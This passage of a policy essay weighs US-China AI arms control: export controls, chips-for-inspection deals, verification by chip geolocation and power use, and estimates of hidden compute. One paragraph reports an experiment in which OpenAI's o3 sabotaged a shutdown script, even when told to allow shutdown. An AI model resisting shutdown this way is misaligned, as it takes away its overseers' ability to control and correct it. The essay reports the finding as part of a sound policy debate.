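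Triolo wrote in mid-2025, before the 2026 agreements, which count against the strongest form of his claim. The Geneva meeting supports his claim better. It was the only meeting the two governments had held on AI risk, and if McGuire's account is right, China spent much of its part of it on the controls. McGuire sees this as proof that Beijing wanted chips rather than safety, but a government would normally raise its main grievance anyway.

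Some of the damage that Triolo describes comes from trade blacklists more than from chip limits. The United States has blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, which makes it harder for them to attend international conferences. No leading Chinese AI company attended a major safety meeting in Singapore in 2025. Washington could keep its chip limits and still make clear that researchers from these organisations may take part in safety work.

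Triolo also proposes relaxing controls on chips used to run finished models, as a confidence-building measure. The H20 licences of July 2025 are a poor test of this idea, because Washington offered them as part of a trade bargain rather than in return for safety commitments.

Graylin and Rosenwasser dispute a different assumption, that China will race ahead whatever the United States does. They point out that public AI services in China must pass a security assessment before release. More than 700 large models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. This suggests that Beijing could accept a rule on testing before release without much difficulty, but it does not show that Chinese reviewers test for the most dangerous abilities, since the reviews also cover political content. Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that a country that put the race above everything else would not have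 refused the H200. This argument is weaker, because a country preparing for a long race might refuse foreign chips to build up its own industry.

Their most troubling claim for efforts to restrain AI is that the controls pushed China to build cheap models and release the weights for free. By their figures, Chinese open models went from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of traffic among its top models in 2026. A treaty cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. But Chinese companies also had other reasons to publish, such as winning customers abroad, and Anthropic reports that they now keep more of their best models private.

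If Graylin and Rosenwasser are right that China is not racing, it would gain little by cheating, and modest agreements should be fairly safe. But they rely on agreements less than the other writers do, because they want the United States to regulate its own companies whether or not China signs.

### Building the controls into a deal

The controls could also become part of an agreement. In 2024 the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", under which the United States and its allies would regulate their own most advanced AI and share its benefits with other members. They would use their hold over the chip supply to keep outsiders from undercutting the rules. The proposed Secure Chips Agreement addresses the problem with China more directly, since it would trade looser controls for verified assurances.

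Both plans would offer China chips in exchange for inspections, rather than simply denying it chips. The United States could then punish cheating by stopping further sales. Access to chips adds to China's v in the condition above, so the agreement can hold under a larger temptation to cheat.

O'Keefe's title recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, treat that programme as a warning, because some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

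China could accept a million chips and then expel the inspectors. Giving China access to a data centre abroad would be safer for Washington, because the supplier could end that access at once. The chips could also be designed to stop working unless their owner regularly renews an electronic permit. But Chinese officials already suspected the H20 of having such a "backdoor", so adding one to protect Washington would confirm one of Beijing's main fears.

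These plans would also restrain the United States, the leader in AI, less than China. If China cheats, the United States can cut off its supply of chips, but China cannot do the same to the United States. Rare earths give China some leverage, though that may fade by the early 2030s. A reciprocal agreement would need Chinese or neutral inspectors in American data centres, which hold most of the world's AI compute. Congress might find such inspections much harder to accept than selling chips to China.

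In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI sits in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military systems are so alike that inspectors would have to look deep inside both, and would learn military and commercial secrets. To make inspections less intrusive, Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring separate hardware for it. Companies would join partly to avoid losing lucrative markets, and access to advanced chips could serve as a similar reward. But a government could still cheat by running a military system on civilian hardware, so the cartel would need some way to detect this.

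### Can anyone count the chips?

Chips are the most promising thing to inspect, because they are physical objects, a few companies make the most advanced ones, and training a leading model takes so many of them. The controls have made inspection easier, since export licences identify the buyers and data-centre operators now have to know which large customers have Chinese parent companies. The number of sites to inspect could also be small. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a student's prize essay, estimates that there are perhaps two dozen leading developers across the United States and China.

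A chip can also help to prove where it is. It holds a secret key and uses it to sign a random message from a trusted server, which measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 4 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 400 kilometres away, because the signal travels both ways. A chip in southern China, about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 20 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fibre. The test shows roughly where a chip is, but not what it is computing.

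The controls have also encouraged smuggling, which means there are chips that no inspector knows about. Suppose an agreement required permission for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, about 26 times what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. The restricted chips that SemiAnalysis estimates are in China are equivalent to at least 1.1 million H100s. If they performed as well as Meta's did, a tenth of them in one place could secretly finish such a run in about nine months. All of them could finish it in under four weeks, although gathering them in one place would be very hard.

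Huawei's output is a smaller problem now and could become a larger one.

| Huawei's annual output, in H100s | If inspectors missed a tenth of one year's chips | Time for a secret run of 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 880,000 (2026) | 88,000 | About 11 months |
| 12 to 18 million (2030, optimistic forecast) | 1.2 to 1.8 million | 16 to 24 days |

Outsiders estimate Huawei's chip production from clues such as its supply of memory. A treaty could require Beijing to open its chip factories, but the controls give it a strong reason to refuse, because an accurate count of their output would show Washington which machine or material to restrict next.

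The controls are only partly responsible for this hidden supply, because China would have built its own chip industry without them, though probably more slowly. But if Chinese companies had been able to buy freely from Nvidia, sales records would cover more of China's compute.

Electricity use gives inspectors another clue, whoever made the chips. A million H100s need about 1.4 gigawatts, which is difficult to hide from satellites and power companies. The 88,000 in the table would need only about 120 megawatts, and Beijing could describe such a site as an ordinary data centre. Inspectors would then have to see what it was running, which raises Vaynman and Volpe's problem again.

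Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty about a rival's AI progress is dangerous even without a treaty. She thinks the most dangerous period is a long one in which neither government knows how close the other is to very capable AI, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Export controls that lead buyers to hide their chips work against that openness.

### The case against signing anything

Dodge and Hochberg believe that no treaty can work. They think China wants one because American courts would enforce it in the United States while the Communist Party ignored it in China, and because a general slowdown helps whoever is behind. They want Washington to deny China chips, software, talent and cloud access without negotiating.

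This seems to contradict McGuire, who says Beijing is extremely sceptical of arms control. Both accounts could be right if China likes international bodies that might slow the United States but dislikes verified limits on itself. That would also explain why Xi could urge safeguards in Washington without offering any inspections.

Their argument about verification is less consistent. They say computing time, model weights, talent and electricity cannot be inspected or capped, but their policy would require Washington to control most of these, as well as chips already sold. A government that can track chips well enough to deny access to them can also count at least some of them for a treaty. According to a note in the article, the AI model Claude largely wrote the part containing this argument from a conversation with one of the authors.

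They also describe an experiment by the research group Palisade in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. They conclude that AI systems are developing "a mind of their own" and then recommend going as fast as possible. Beating China would not solve that problem, since an American system could escape control as easily as a Chinese one.

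R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* makes a more careful case for holding talks without signing an agreement. It cites the Soviet Union, which secretly built a huge biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 ban. That treaty had no inspectors, so the example is much stronger evidence against unverified agreements than against verified ones. R Street would keep crisis channels and voluntary norms, which are roughly what the two presidents have agreed. Former officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) add that talks give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses.

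Opponents are probably right that China could hide cheating more easily than the United States. American employees, journalists and members of Congress expose secrets, and courts can enforce the law. But this openness would also help persuade Beijing that Washington was complying, which matters most when the United States is far ahead. It offers less protection against a public withdrawal. The United States legally left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and a country with a large lead in AI could leave an AI agreement the same way.

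### Near parity or far apart?

The size of the gap changes which country is harder to hold to a deal. These invented numbers use the condition g < 9dv.

| Situation | Value of the deal each year (v) | Gain from cheating each year (g) | Chance of discovery needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near parity, either state | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| Wide gap, state behind | 2 | 1 | 6% |
| Wide gap, state ahead | 0.2 | 1 | 56% |

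When the two states are nearly equal in AI, both fear losing and either could pull ahead by cheating, so each needs good inspections of the other. When the gap is wide, the state behind is easy to satisfy, as McGuire expects, but the leader is not. A leader that valued the deal at only 0.1 a year would prefer to cheat even if it were certain to be caught.

The superpowers' nuclear negotiations partly support both views. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused a plan that would have stopped its own programme before the Americans disarmed, and tested a bomb three years later. In 1963 the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but the two countries agreed to stop tests above ground and under water, most of which each could monitor from outside the other's territory. They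 capped long-range missiles only in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, and used satellites to check compliance.

A wide gap therefore does not prevent agreement, but the resulting deals may be modest or short-lived. A leader will usually want terms that preserve its advantage. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, another of R Street's examples, allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed the United States. Japan accepted the ratio, then gave notice in 1934 that it would leave and built without limits. China might accept a similar ratio for compute while Huawei is short of memory, then reject it once the shortage has passed.

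Waiting for a wider gap also uses up time in which inspectors could still count most of China's chips. Even if tighter controls halved the pace of Chinese progress, waiting for McGuire's wider gap would delay talks until sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2029. By then Huawei could be close to making so many chips that a small counting error could hide a very large training run.
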